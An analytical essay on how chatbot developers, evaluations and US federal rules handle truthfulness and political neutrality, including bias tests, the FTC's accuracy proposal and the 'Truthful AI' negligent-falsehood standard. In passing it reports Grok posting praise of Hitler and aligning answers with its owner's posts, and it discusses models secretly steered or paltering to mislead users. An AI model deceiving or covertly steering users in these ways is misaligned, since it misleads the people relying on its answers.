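Bengio and colleagues also admit a limit on moral claims. People who disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false can still agree that "A said 'torture is wrong'" is one or the other. But if "torture is wrong" is also true or false, the system, like human scientists, has no guarantee of finding the moral truth. Their argument for its accuracy covers only claims with a definite truth-value. On the carbon tax, the system could estimate the fall in emissions and record who thinks the cost is fair. Its developer would still need a policy for answering questions about what should be done.

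### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version, dated 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and reorganised it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

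In the October 2025 version, OpenAI sets different policies for different kinds of question. On factual questions, the model should rely on reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the model should plainly call slavery and genocide wrong. The model should also avoid false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view.

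For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI's rule resembles due weight. The model should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each position attention in proportion to its "acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can diverge, as they once did for continental drift, and the rule doesn't specify which takes priority.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about this instruction, though it bars some kinds of intentional deception. Its rules are stricter for ChatGPT itself, where other companies may not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

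According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the rules again in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the assumption that the sun caused recent warming. OpenAI doesn't claim that its models always follow the rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and describe tests that measure how closely models follow it.

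Anthropic has published a similar document for Claude, called a constitution. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and generally keep its opinions to itself unless asked, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should make the best case for most viewpoints on request, present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and stay accurate on politically sensitive topics. Companies that build on Claude can change these defaults within limits, as they can with OpenAI's models.

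Under the constitution's honesty rules, Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. A change to the CDC's website would therefore not by itself justify a change in Claude's answer about autism. This gives Claude a great deal of responsibility, because it could misjudge the evidence on a question where the official body is right.

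Anthropic also asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty about moral questions, which is harder to check than calibration on factual claims. A tester can count how many of the predictions a model makes with 90% confidence come true, but has no comparable record of how many of its moral judgements were right.

xAI, the company that develops Grok, states its aim more simply. Its founder, Elon Musk, has said that Grok should be maximally truth-seeking. A system prompt that xAI published in May 2025 told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025, xAI added that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line within days, after Grok had posted praise of Hitler.

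Later that month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering contested questions. xAI explained that the model had tried to align its answers with the company's views, and changed the prompt to require independent analysis. Telling a model to seek the truth doesn't specify which sources it should trust when it can't check a claim itself. An instruction to distrust mainstream authority is one way to fill that gap, but it will increase errors on subjects where the mainstream is usually right.

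Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, a chatbot should say that people are causing global warming and describe several views on a carbon tax. The carbon tax question also has a factual part, the tax's effect on emissions, which is harder to recognise. A chatbot that treats the whole question as political might present that effect as a matter of opinion.

### How developers measure neutrality

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that uses pairs of prompts on the same issue from opposite political sides, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include tasks such as persuasive essays, jokes and questions about research. A grading model judges whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records refusals and whether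 each reply acknowledges opposing views.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison was not entirely equal, because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which told it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, although GPT-5 agreed with its judgements on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Agreement between models offers limited reassurance, since two models can make the same mistakes. The test also focused on US politics. It looked mainly at single replies, so it would miss a bias that develops over a long conversation.

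By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site ran its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts on the Sonnet and Haiku models, and a judge from another company rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. A test this small can't confirm a figure of 99%, because a model that is even-handed only 92% of the time would pass all 36 pairs about once in 20 attempts.

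Essays arguing for one party are also unlike most political conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where candidates stood on an issue, for which accuracy matters more than symmetry.

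OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal prompts drew more biased replies than strongly charged conservative ones.

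OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure looks small partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If 5.75% of ChatGPT's replies were political, the same share as in Claude's US conversations, 0.01% of all replies would equal about one in 575 political replies.

The paired prompts test whether a model treats two requests alike, but not whether its replies are true. A model that invented equally convincing studies for both sides could get a perfect score. An honest model could lose points if one prompt asked for research showing that people are warming the planet and the other for research showing that they are not, because it would find far more of the first. Presenting the evidence for both claims as equally strong would be false balance.

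Rozado and Tetlock's *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems* (2026) proposes a framework that separates viewpoint preferences from epistemic integrity. A model could favour a carbon tax and still describe the evidence against one fairly. Another could express no preference but accept weak studies that support a tax and criticise equally weak ones that oppose it. Counting the second model's political opinions would not reveal this uneven treatment, but a tester could detect it by giving the model two studies with the same methods and opposite results and asking it to rate how reliable each is.

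### When the evidence favours one party

Training a model to be truthful might change its apparent politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score replies during post-training, to score true statements above false ones. They then had these models score more than 13,000 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

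The training data contained little openly political material, so partisan examples do not fully explain the preference. It was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. On climate, it may partly reflect facts that one party accepts more readily than the other. That explanation works less well for unions, because many of the statements about them express values that no factual dataset could show to be true. The models may also have kept a political lean from their earlier training, or learned to associate truth with a style of writing more common on the left.

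Agreeing with one party more often than the other is not enough to show that a model is biased. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing party disagree on ten factual questions, and the evidence supports the left on seven and the right on three. A model that answers all ten correctly will agree with the left more than twice as often as with the right. To agree with each party five times, it would have to answer at least two questions incorrectly.

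A better measure compares the model's errors in each direction:

bias toward the left = (errors favouring the left / questions where the right is correct) − (errors favouring the right / questions where the left is correct)

The fully accurate model scores zero. The model that gets two questions wrong, and so matches each party's answers equally often, scores 0 − 2/7, a bias of about 29 percentage points toward the right.

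The result still depends on who chooses the questions and writes the answer key. A test with many questions on climate and evolution would tend to make an accurate model look left-leaning. A test with many questions on whether rent control discourages new housing, or whether nuclear power is safe, might make the same model look right-leaning. A government that requires language models to be neutral, as the US government does for those it buys, has to decide whether it wants equal agreement or equal accuracy, because a model often can't provide both.

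Questions about values have no answer key, so paired prompts suit them better. On a carbon tax, a tester could check the model's estimates of emissions and costs against published research, then use paired prompts to see whether it argues equally well for and against making people today pay to benefit later generations.

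## US federal rules on truth-seeking and undisclosed steering

The US government has addressed hidden bias in AI as both a buyer and a regulator. It requires its agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, which it calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has proposed treating some undisclosed steering as deception. Neither the purchasing rule nor the FTC proposal requires an AI system to repeat the scientific consensus or an official position, but both could affect how firmly a model states either.

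### What the purchasing order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes his explanation: "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models." He is more measured in the order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), where he accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work but argues that it is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

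He gives three examples without naming the products. An image generator changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A chatbot asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Only the image generator got historical facts wrong. The refusal was unequal treatment, and the answer about the apocalypse was a moral judgement that most people would find absurd. The order's two principles are meant to cover all of these failures:

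| Principle | Requirement | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking | Be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis | Who decides what is true |
| Truth-seeking | Prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Whether inquiry means following the consensus or questioning it |
| Truth-seeking | Acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Which information is reliable |
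| Ideological neutrality | Do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) | Which other views are dogmas |
| Ideological neutrality | Do not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user prompts them or can readily find them | How easy they must be to find |

The closest the order comes to mentioning consensus is the phrase "scientific inquiry", which describes an activity rather than a list of accepted conclusions. The order does not name the CDC, the National Academies or any other body as the authority on those conclusions, so the truthful answer under the order did not change when the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025. Without a named authority, the agency that buys the model has to judge whether its answers are truthful. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government,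 although a vendor could still bring an ordinary dispute over its contract.

The clause on uncertainty describes calibration reasonably well. The word "reliable" also guards against false balance, since a forum post that disputes a well-tested finding doesn't make the reliable information contradictory. But this protection depends on the judgment of the official applying it. An official could, for instance, have cited the Energy Department's 2025 climate report as reliable information that contradicted the National Academies.

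The order describes DEI partly in terms of accuracy and partly in terms of subject matter. Its description includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which any rule on accuracy would cover, and also incorporating "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an official asks a model whether employers discriminate by race. Economists have studied this by sending employers matching applications under different names, and a truthful answer would describe what they found. The answer might use one of the listed concepts, but a sensible reading of the order would allow this because the official's question prompted it. A nervous vendor might still train its model to avoid the subject.

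Trump instructed the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A company could therefore argue that a political judgement it had disclosed was acceptable. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, so a vendor can't excuse a false answer by publishing the instruction that produced it.

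### From the order to a contract

The budget office issued its guidance about three weeks after its 120-day deadline. Its director, Russell Vought, signed memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. His restatement of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", which makes the principle look more even-handed but removes its only example of a dogma.

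The memorandum applies to any language model an agency procures, however the agency plans to use it. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, but they should check those models against the principles before using them. The memorandum doesn't cover chatbots that a contractor's employees use incidentally for office work.

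From the day Vought signed, new solicitations had to include terms on the principles. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest when they next extend the contract. By 11 March 2026, every agency had to update its purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Employees could use this channel to report a chatbot's answer about vaccines that they thought was wrong, or a correct answer that they disliked.

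Vendors have to supply four things at a minimum:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document, usually called a model card or system card, covering training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles

This requirement adds little work for the leading developers, which already publish usage policies and system cards. An agency also learns little from it about whether a model is truthful, unless the test scores happen to cover the subjects the agency cares about.

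An agency can ask for more if it plans a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public. It may request information about any training that affects factual accuracy, and about system prompts that govern how the model answers when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It may also ask for accuracy scores and the results of bias tests. Vought's example is testing a model with pairs of prompts on political topics, as Anthropic does.

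Agencies may also ask whether any of the model's training took place abroad, and whether the developer has modified the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. That would cover changes made for a US state as well as for the European Union. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable.

He expects the relative importance of the two principles to depend on how a system is used. He notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. This is sensible, because getting the date of a break-in wrong is a problem for users whatever their politics.

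If an agency concludes that a model doesn't meet the terms of its contract, it must give the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default and charge the vendor for decommissioning the system. To support termination, Vought asks agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. Although Vought mentions only termination, that label might also help the government if it used the False Claims Act to sue a vendor for lying about compliance. The Act allows triple damages.

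The budget director's memorandum largely leaves the wording of the contract terms to each agency. He expects the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to supply sample terms. Two agencies could therefore buy the same model under different clauses and disagree about whether the same answer complies. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

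Although the order concerns only purchasing, it could influence what the public sees. A developer that sells one model to everyone may find it easier to change the shared model than to maintain a special version for the government. It could also leave the model alone and write a separate system prompt for federal customers, which would be cheaper and would limit the effect. (The government has more freedom to set conditions on what it buys than on what companies offer everyone else.)

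### How the FTC defines deception

The FTC's authority extends to the products that companies sell to the public. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC explained in a 1983 policy statement how it identifies deception. It applies a test with three parts:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
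3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

The FTC used this test against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. That was a representation about the product that a reasonable customer might have believed, and it was material because the customer might then have gone without a lawyer. Free Press (2026), a US advocacy group, notes that the FTC doesn't have to show that any particular customer was misled. The company's motive doesn't matter either.

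Claims like DoNotPay's are relatively easy to test because a lawyer can check the chatbot's legal work. In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying the same principles to a developer's training aims, which customers can't see.

### The proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The FTC's proposed policy statement begins with how companies advertise their AI systems. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and similar material from OpenAI. The FTC infers from this marketing that the companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to produce the best output that technology and resources allow. It reasons that consumers therefore expect a system to pursue their own objectives, and that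 a company that secretly steers it toward different ones is likely to deceive them.

*A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's opinion column for privacy professionals, quotes the commissioners as acknowledging that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with clarity, relevance and brevity. A user may also ask for something inaccurate, such as a funny story about Vikings on the Moon. The proposal is about objectives that the user neither set nor would reasonably expect.

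It excludes ordinary errors, such as hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology, because the developer was still trying to provide a correct answer. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that a company could still get into trouble for misrepresenting how often its model hallucinates. A developer may therefore be at risk if it deliberately changes a single historical fact, but is safe if its model invents court cases and it is honest about the problem.

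The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. For instance, no women sat in the first US Congress. If a developer trained its model to name a few when asked how many did, because it thought women should have been there, the answer would be deliberately false. If the developer instead trained the model to answer "none" and add that women in most states could not vote in federal elections at the time, it would be choosing context, which is much harder to call a distortion.

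The FTC's evidence that developers do anything like this is thin. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that the agency relies on one news report characterising an employee's remarks. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, suggests that the agency hold itself to something like the standard it sets for advertisers, who must have a reasonable basis for their claims.

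A company can avoid deception by disclosing its aims. A passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) requires the disclosure to make clear that the company is prioritising objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the disclosure must be more visible and more persistent the further the system departs from what users expect. So a chatbot that presents itself on every screen as a campaign tool for one party could argue for that party without being deceptive.

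As far as the public record shows, the proposal has not become final policy. The commissioners approved it 2–0 and accepted comments until 31 July 2026. At the end of August, the official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still classed it as proposed. Even a final version would create no new legal duty. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, another law firm's summary, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. To punish a company, the FTC would still have to bring a case under Section 5 and prove each part of the test.

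### The argument for the proposal

The basic principle has support well beyond the administration. If a travel chatbot promised impartial advice but secretly recommended whichever hotel paid the highest commission, most people would call that deceptive, even if everything it said about the hotel were true. A hidden political aim seems no more acceptable than a hidden commercial one, provided that users would care about it.

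Users also have few ways to detect such an aim. Someone comparing two chatbots can see that they disagree about a tax, but not that one developer rewarded its model for favouring the tax. In a joint comment, State Attorneys General (2026) agree with the FTC that consumers rely on what AI companies say publicly. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer-protection issue because people use them for financial, legal and medical questions.

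Sayyed also accepts that companies can deceive consumers by hiding what their systems aim to do, and he praises the proposal's standard for disclosure and its exclusion of ordinary error. He objects to how the FTC reasons from a sound principle to a claim about a whole industry.

### What consumers expect

The FTC has little evidence of what people think developers train models to do. Its main statistic, from a magazine column about Anthropic's research, is that more than 90% of users do not check an AI system's output for accuracy. Sayyed replies that this shows people rely on the output, but does not show how they expect the model to be trained. Someone may accept a chatbot's answer unchecked and still assume that its developer trained it to be polite and cautious and to refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

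This gap matters under the FTC's rules. When an advertisement states a claim outright, the agency can decide for itself what the claim means. When the claim is only implied and its meaning is unclear, the 1983 statement calls for outside evidence that reasonable consumers understand it that way. Sayyed considers slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" too vague to count as promises, and the law generally treats such exaggerations as puffery. "Accurate" is more definite, but a developer that promises accuracy has not promised that it had no other aims.

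Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Researchers could show one group of people a company's advertisements and another group neutral descriptions of the same chatbot, then ask both what the developer trained it to do. If the advertisements made people more likely to answer "to be as accurate as possible", the marketing would have created that expectation. The researchers could then describe a hidden aim and ask whether participants would still use the chatbot, which would help show whether the aim was material. The results might differ between a chatbot sold as a research tool and one sold as a companion, which is a reason to examine companies separately.

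Competition might also limit the harm. Sayyed notes that, under the 1983 statement, the FTC should look more closely before bringing a case about a cheap product that people buy often and can easily evaluate. People can try several chatbots at little cost, and researchers publish comparisons of them. But users cannot easily evaluate an answer about an unfamiliar disease, so this argument is weaker for medical advice than for answers they can judge themselves.

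### Accuracy in open-ended answers

The proposal assumes that the FTC can tell a distorted answer from an undistorted one. It can do this for factual questions, such as how many women served in the first Congress. But the FTC cites conversations about relationships, personal development and spirituality as evidence of how much people trust chatbots. If a user asks whether to forgive an unfaithful husband, one chatbot might stress commitment and another independence. The FTC cannot measure distortion in either reply because the question has no correct answer.

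This problem goes beyond the one that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and ZwillGen emphasise, which is that there is no untouched model to serve as a baseline. Even a developer who knew all the facts would have to choose values, or a way of presenting several, before the chatbot could answer.

Sayyed's remedy is to limit the policy to things an investigator can verify even when the user's question has no answer. These include whether the system followed a constraint that the company advertised, consulted the sources it named, and avoided data that the company promised not to use. If a company advertised a medical chatbot as relying only on published trials, but also trained it to use a supplement seller's brochures, the FTC could prove the mismatch from the company's records without ruling on whether the supplement works.

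This would make the policy less ambitious, since it would not catch a developer that made no specific promises and quietly trained its model to favour one party. But the FTC could go somewhat further than Sayyed's three questions on plain matters of fact. If training records show that a developer told evaluators to reject a correct answer because it was politically unwelcome, the agency has both a known fact and evidence of intent.

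Safety rules are another difficulty for the proposal. A footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the law does not protect. Sayyed observes that a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal has also been denied what she asked for. He asks the FTC either to apply its principle to every hidden objective or to show that consumers expect some and not others. A survey might well support the FTC's exemptions, since most people probably expect a chatbot to refuse to write a virus. The commissioners haven't produced such a survey, and their examples of wrongful steering mostly involve aims associated with the left.

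The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that correcting bias lowers accuracy. Correcting bias can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the error. Suppose that 80% of loan applicants in each of two groups would repay, but a model trained on too little data about one group predicts only 60% for it. Raising that prediction to 80% makes the model both fairer and more accurate. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, forcing the model to predict 70% for both groups would make it wrong by 10 points for each, and the FTC's concern applies only to cases like this, where the true rates differ.

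### Overriding state law

The FTC wrote the proposal partly because Trump had ordered it to. In Executive Order 14365, signed on the same day as Vought's memorandum, he told the agency to explain how Section 5 would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. The FTC (2026) names Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems as one that might push developers to distort outputs.

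The FTC reasons that if a state makes a developer liable when its system contributes to discriminatory outcomes, the developer will avoid liability by changing the outputs without telling users, who still expect the most accurate result. Since this would be deceptive under federal law, the FTC concludes that the state cannot require it.

The argument is weak because it assumes the developer won't tell users that it adjusted its model. The FTC accepts that a prominent disclosure can prevent deception, so a developer could comply with both laws by adjusting its model to satisfy Colorado's and announcing that it had done so. Sayyed concludes that the supposed conflict disappears under the FTC's own theory.

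Courts can also find a conflict when a state law is an obstacle to the purpose of a federal one, even if a company could obey both. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might argue that such state laws encourage changes that are hard to disclose fully. A lender using an AI system might not know how the developer had adjusted it, let alone be able to explain it to each applicant. This argument is better than claiming that a company cannot obey both laws, but it is about practical difficulty, and Sayyed doubts that burdensome disclosure is enough to override a state law.

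Judges, not the FTC, decide whether federal law overrides state law. They start by presuming that it does not in areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection, and they give limited weight to an agency's opinion that has not gone through formal rulemaking. Sayyed argues that the FTC would have to use the slower procedure that Congress laid down, with advance notice, hearings and court review, to create binding rules for the whole industry.

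Part of the FTC's claim holds despite these objections. A developer that falsely advertises its system as unaltered cannot defend itself by saying that a state law required the alteration. Sayyed recommends replacing the discussion of preemption with that simpler point.

### Pressure without a lawsuit

A company may change its model long before any judge considers these arguments. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns that any perceived bias could become grounds for an FTC inquiry. The agency can order companies to hand over detailed reports without first accusing them of breaking the law. It did this to seven chatbot companies in September 2025, in an inquiry about child safety. Answering such an order costs money and may attract bad publicity, so a company might soften a few of its model's answers to avoid one, even if it expected to win in court.

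The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, compares the proposal with a February 2026 warning to Apple News, in which the FTC suggested that the service's selection of news could deceive its users. Cato objects that in both cases the FTC would be making subjective judgements about what counts as the best output or as an ideological distortion. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the proposal withdrawn, arguing that it ties the agency to a political agenda.

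The FTC's structure makes this worry more serious. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that both commissioners who voted for the proposal are Republicans and that they acted on an executive order. After a Supreme Court decision on the removal of commissioners, the firm also expects commissioners whom a president can dismiss at will to follow his priorities more closely, with less continuity between administrations.

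The theory could, however, also be used against this kind of pressure. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, reports that the FTC's examples of worrying conduct include changing outputs in response to political or public pressure. A company that quietly made its model vaguer about vaccines to please federal officials would therefore be steering it toward an undisclosed objective. It is unclear whether the FTC would bring a case against a company for doing what the administration wanted.

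### A model that states the climate consensus firmly

A developer might train its model to answer "Are people causing global warming?" with "Yes, mainly by burning fossil fuels," by having evaluators reward this reply and mark down vague ones. This is steering in the broad sense, but whether it conflicts with either federal text depends on why the developer did it and what else the model says.

| What the developer trains the model to do | Under the purchasing order | Under the FTC's proposal |
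|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence, which now supports a firm "yes" | Meets the truth-seeking principle | Not deceptive, because users expect accuracy |
| Repeat the UN climate panel's conclusion even if new evidence overturns it | True for now, but hard to reconcile with scientific inquiry | Possibly deceptive if the company advertises independent analysis and hides the rule |
| Hide real uncertainties so that users will support cutting emissions | Breaks the truth-seeking principle, and the neutrality principle too if the aim is hidden | Likely to be deceptive without a prominent disclosure |
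| Call the cause an open question to please officials | Breaks the truth-seeking principle | Likely to be deceptive without a prominent disclosure |

In the first two rows, the model gives the same answer today. An agency testing only the model's outputs could not tell the two cases apart, but it might be able to with training records or a published specification. The difference would start to matter if a scientific discovery undermined the panel's conclusion. The FTC might also struggle to show that the hidden rule was material while the answer remained correct, since many users would be happy to have the panel's view.

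The developer would also need to make the model firmer on some questions than on others. Scientists are very sure that people are causing the warming, but less sure how much warming would eventually follow if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The UN panel's 2021 assessment put the likely figure between 2.5 and 4°C. A model that gave a single number as settled fact would break the order's clause on uncertainty, even if it was right about the cause. If the developer also trained it to recommend a carbon tax, that would add a value judgement, which the neutrality principle covers.

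Under the ordinary meaning of both texts, a firm and well-calibrated answer about the cause counts as accurate. But officials could reach the opposite result without changing either text. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency could cite the "remaining scientific controversies" mentioned in the agency's 2026 repeal as proof that reliable information is contradictory, and tell the vendor to make the model's answer less certain. Another could call the firm answer an ideological dogma, because the words "such as DEI" leave the list of dogmas open.

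A later administration could use the same clauses in the other direction. It might treat doubt that humans are causing global warming as the dogma and ask vendors to remove it. Under new commissioners, the FTC could investigate a developer for secretly training its model to sound less sure than the evidence warrants. Both moves would push models toward the scientific consensus on climate, but they would depend on officials' discretion just as much as a push away from it would.

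The purchasing rules would be easy to reverse, because a president can revoke or rewrite an executive order without Congress, and a budget director can replace the memorandum or let it lapse. Changing the result of an FTC case would be harder. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges interpret laws such as Section 5 without deferring to the agency. The FTC would have to prove what the company promised and that its training departed from it, and the company could call climate scientists to testify that the firm answer was correct.

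Publishing the rule for climate answers, with its supporting sources and test results, would help a developer under either administration. Disclosure would largely remove the accusation of a hidden aim if users could easily see the rule. An agency that disagreed with the answer could still object under the truth-seeking principle, which has no exception for disclosure. The developer would then have to change the model or risk losing the contract while it argued about the science.

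## Proposals and laws that impose a duty of truthfulness

Neither the US purchasing order nor the FTC's proposal makes it unlawful for a chatbot to give a member of the public a false answer. Researchers and lawmakers have designed duties that come closer to doing so. They differ in what triggers the duty, who decides whether a company has breached it, and what happens to the company afterwards.

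### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) set out one of the most detailed proposals a year before ChatGPT appeared. Laws against human lying often require proof of intent to deceive, harm, or both. Intent is hard to establish for a program, and tracing harm is expensive, so the paper proposes judging AI systems by what they state. It also argues that a duty of honesty would be too weak on its own, because a developer could satisfy it by training a system to believe a convenient falsehood.

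Since no system can be right about everything, they apply the standard to "negligent falsehoods". A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of its time should have been able to recognise this. This depends on what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and how much care the subject requires. In the earlier example of the nurse and the recalled vaccine, a chatbot that finds the recall notice and still calls the batch safe has stated a negligent falsehood. A chatbot without a search tool could also be negligent if it said without qualification that the batch was safe, because it should have been able to recognise that its information might be out of date.

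Even a claim that is more likely true than false can breach the standard if the system sounds much surer than the evidence justifies. For questions that evaluators can't settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident answers on either side and permit hedged ones. A system could even suggest that the Earth is flat, as long as it admitted that almost every scientist disagrees.

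The standard does not directly cover paltering, in which an AI misleads the user with statements that are each true. The proposed remedy is for the user to ask a follow-up question, such as whether an independent auditor would judge the last three minutes of conversation misleading. If the auditor has a public record of past rulings, a false "no" from the AI would be a negligent falsehood. The remedy works only if the user is suspicious enough to ask.

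Two kinds of body would apply the standard. A certifier would examine a system before release, and would need full access to it and some guarantee that the company deploys the same version. An adjudicator would rule on statements people challenge after release, and would need records of the conversations. Penalties would rise sharply with the severity of the falsehood, and a company could lose its certificate. The scheme could be voluntary, or compulsory within an app store, an industry or a country.

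### The fear of capture

Evans and colleagues worried that political interests would take over these bodies. A government might appoint sympathetic adjudicators, and their errors could persist after they left if later adjudicators relied on their rulings as precedents or on AI systems approved under them. A captured certifier could go further and approve only systems trained to hold the politically preferred view.

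Evaluators can also make honest mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a public health agency wanted an AI system to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. The World Health Organization had announced in March 2020 that it was not, so an adjudicator who deferred to the WHO would have penalised a true and useful statement.

The paper's main safeguard is to let AI systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. A system could warn that the adjudicator would probably consider its next statement false, then make the statement so that people could reassess it. Evans and colleagues would treat a ban on even caveated opinions as a warning sign. They also want adjudicators to rely on evidence over precedent and to keep reopening their rulings. With several evaluation bodies, one group would find it harder to control them all but easier to capture at least one. A decentralised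 body modelled on Wikipedia or a prediction market might avoid this trade-off.

The right to add a caveat reduces the harm a captured adjudicator can do but does not eliminate it. If an adjudicator adopted the CDC's present position on vaccines and autism, a chatbot could still answer that vaccines do not cause autism, but it would have to attach a warning. It could repeat the agency's claim that studies have not ruled out a link without one. A parent who compared the two answers might trust the agency's claim over the accurate answer.

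### Careless speech

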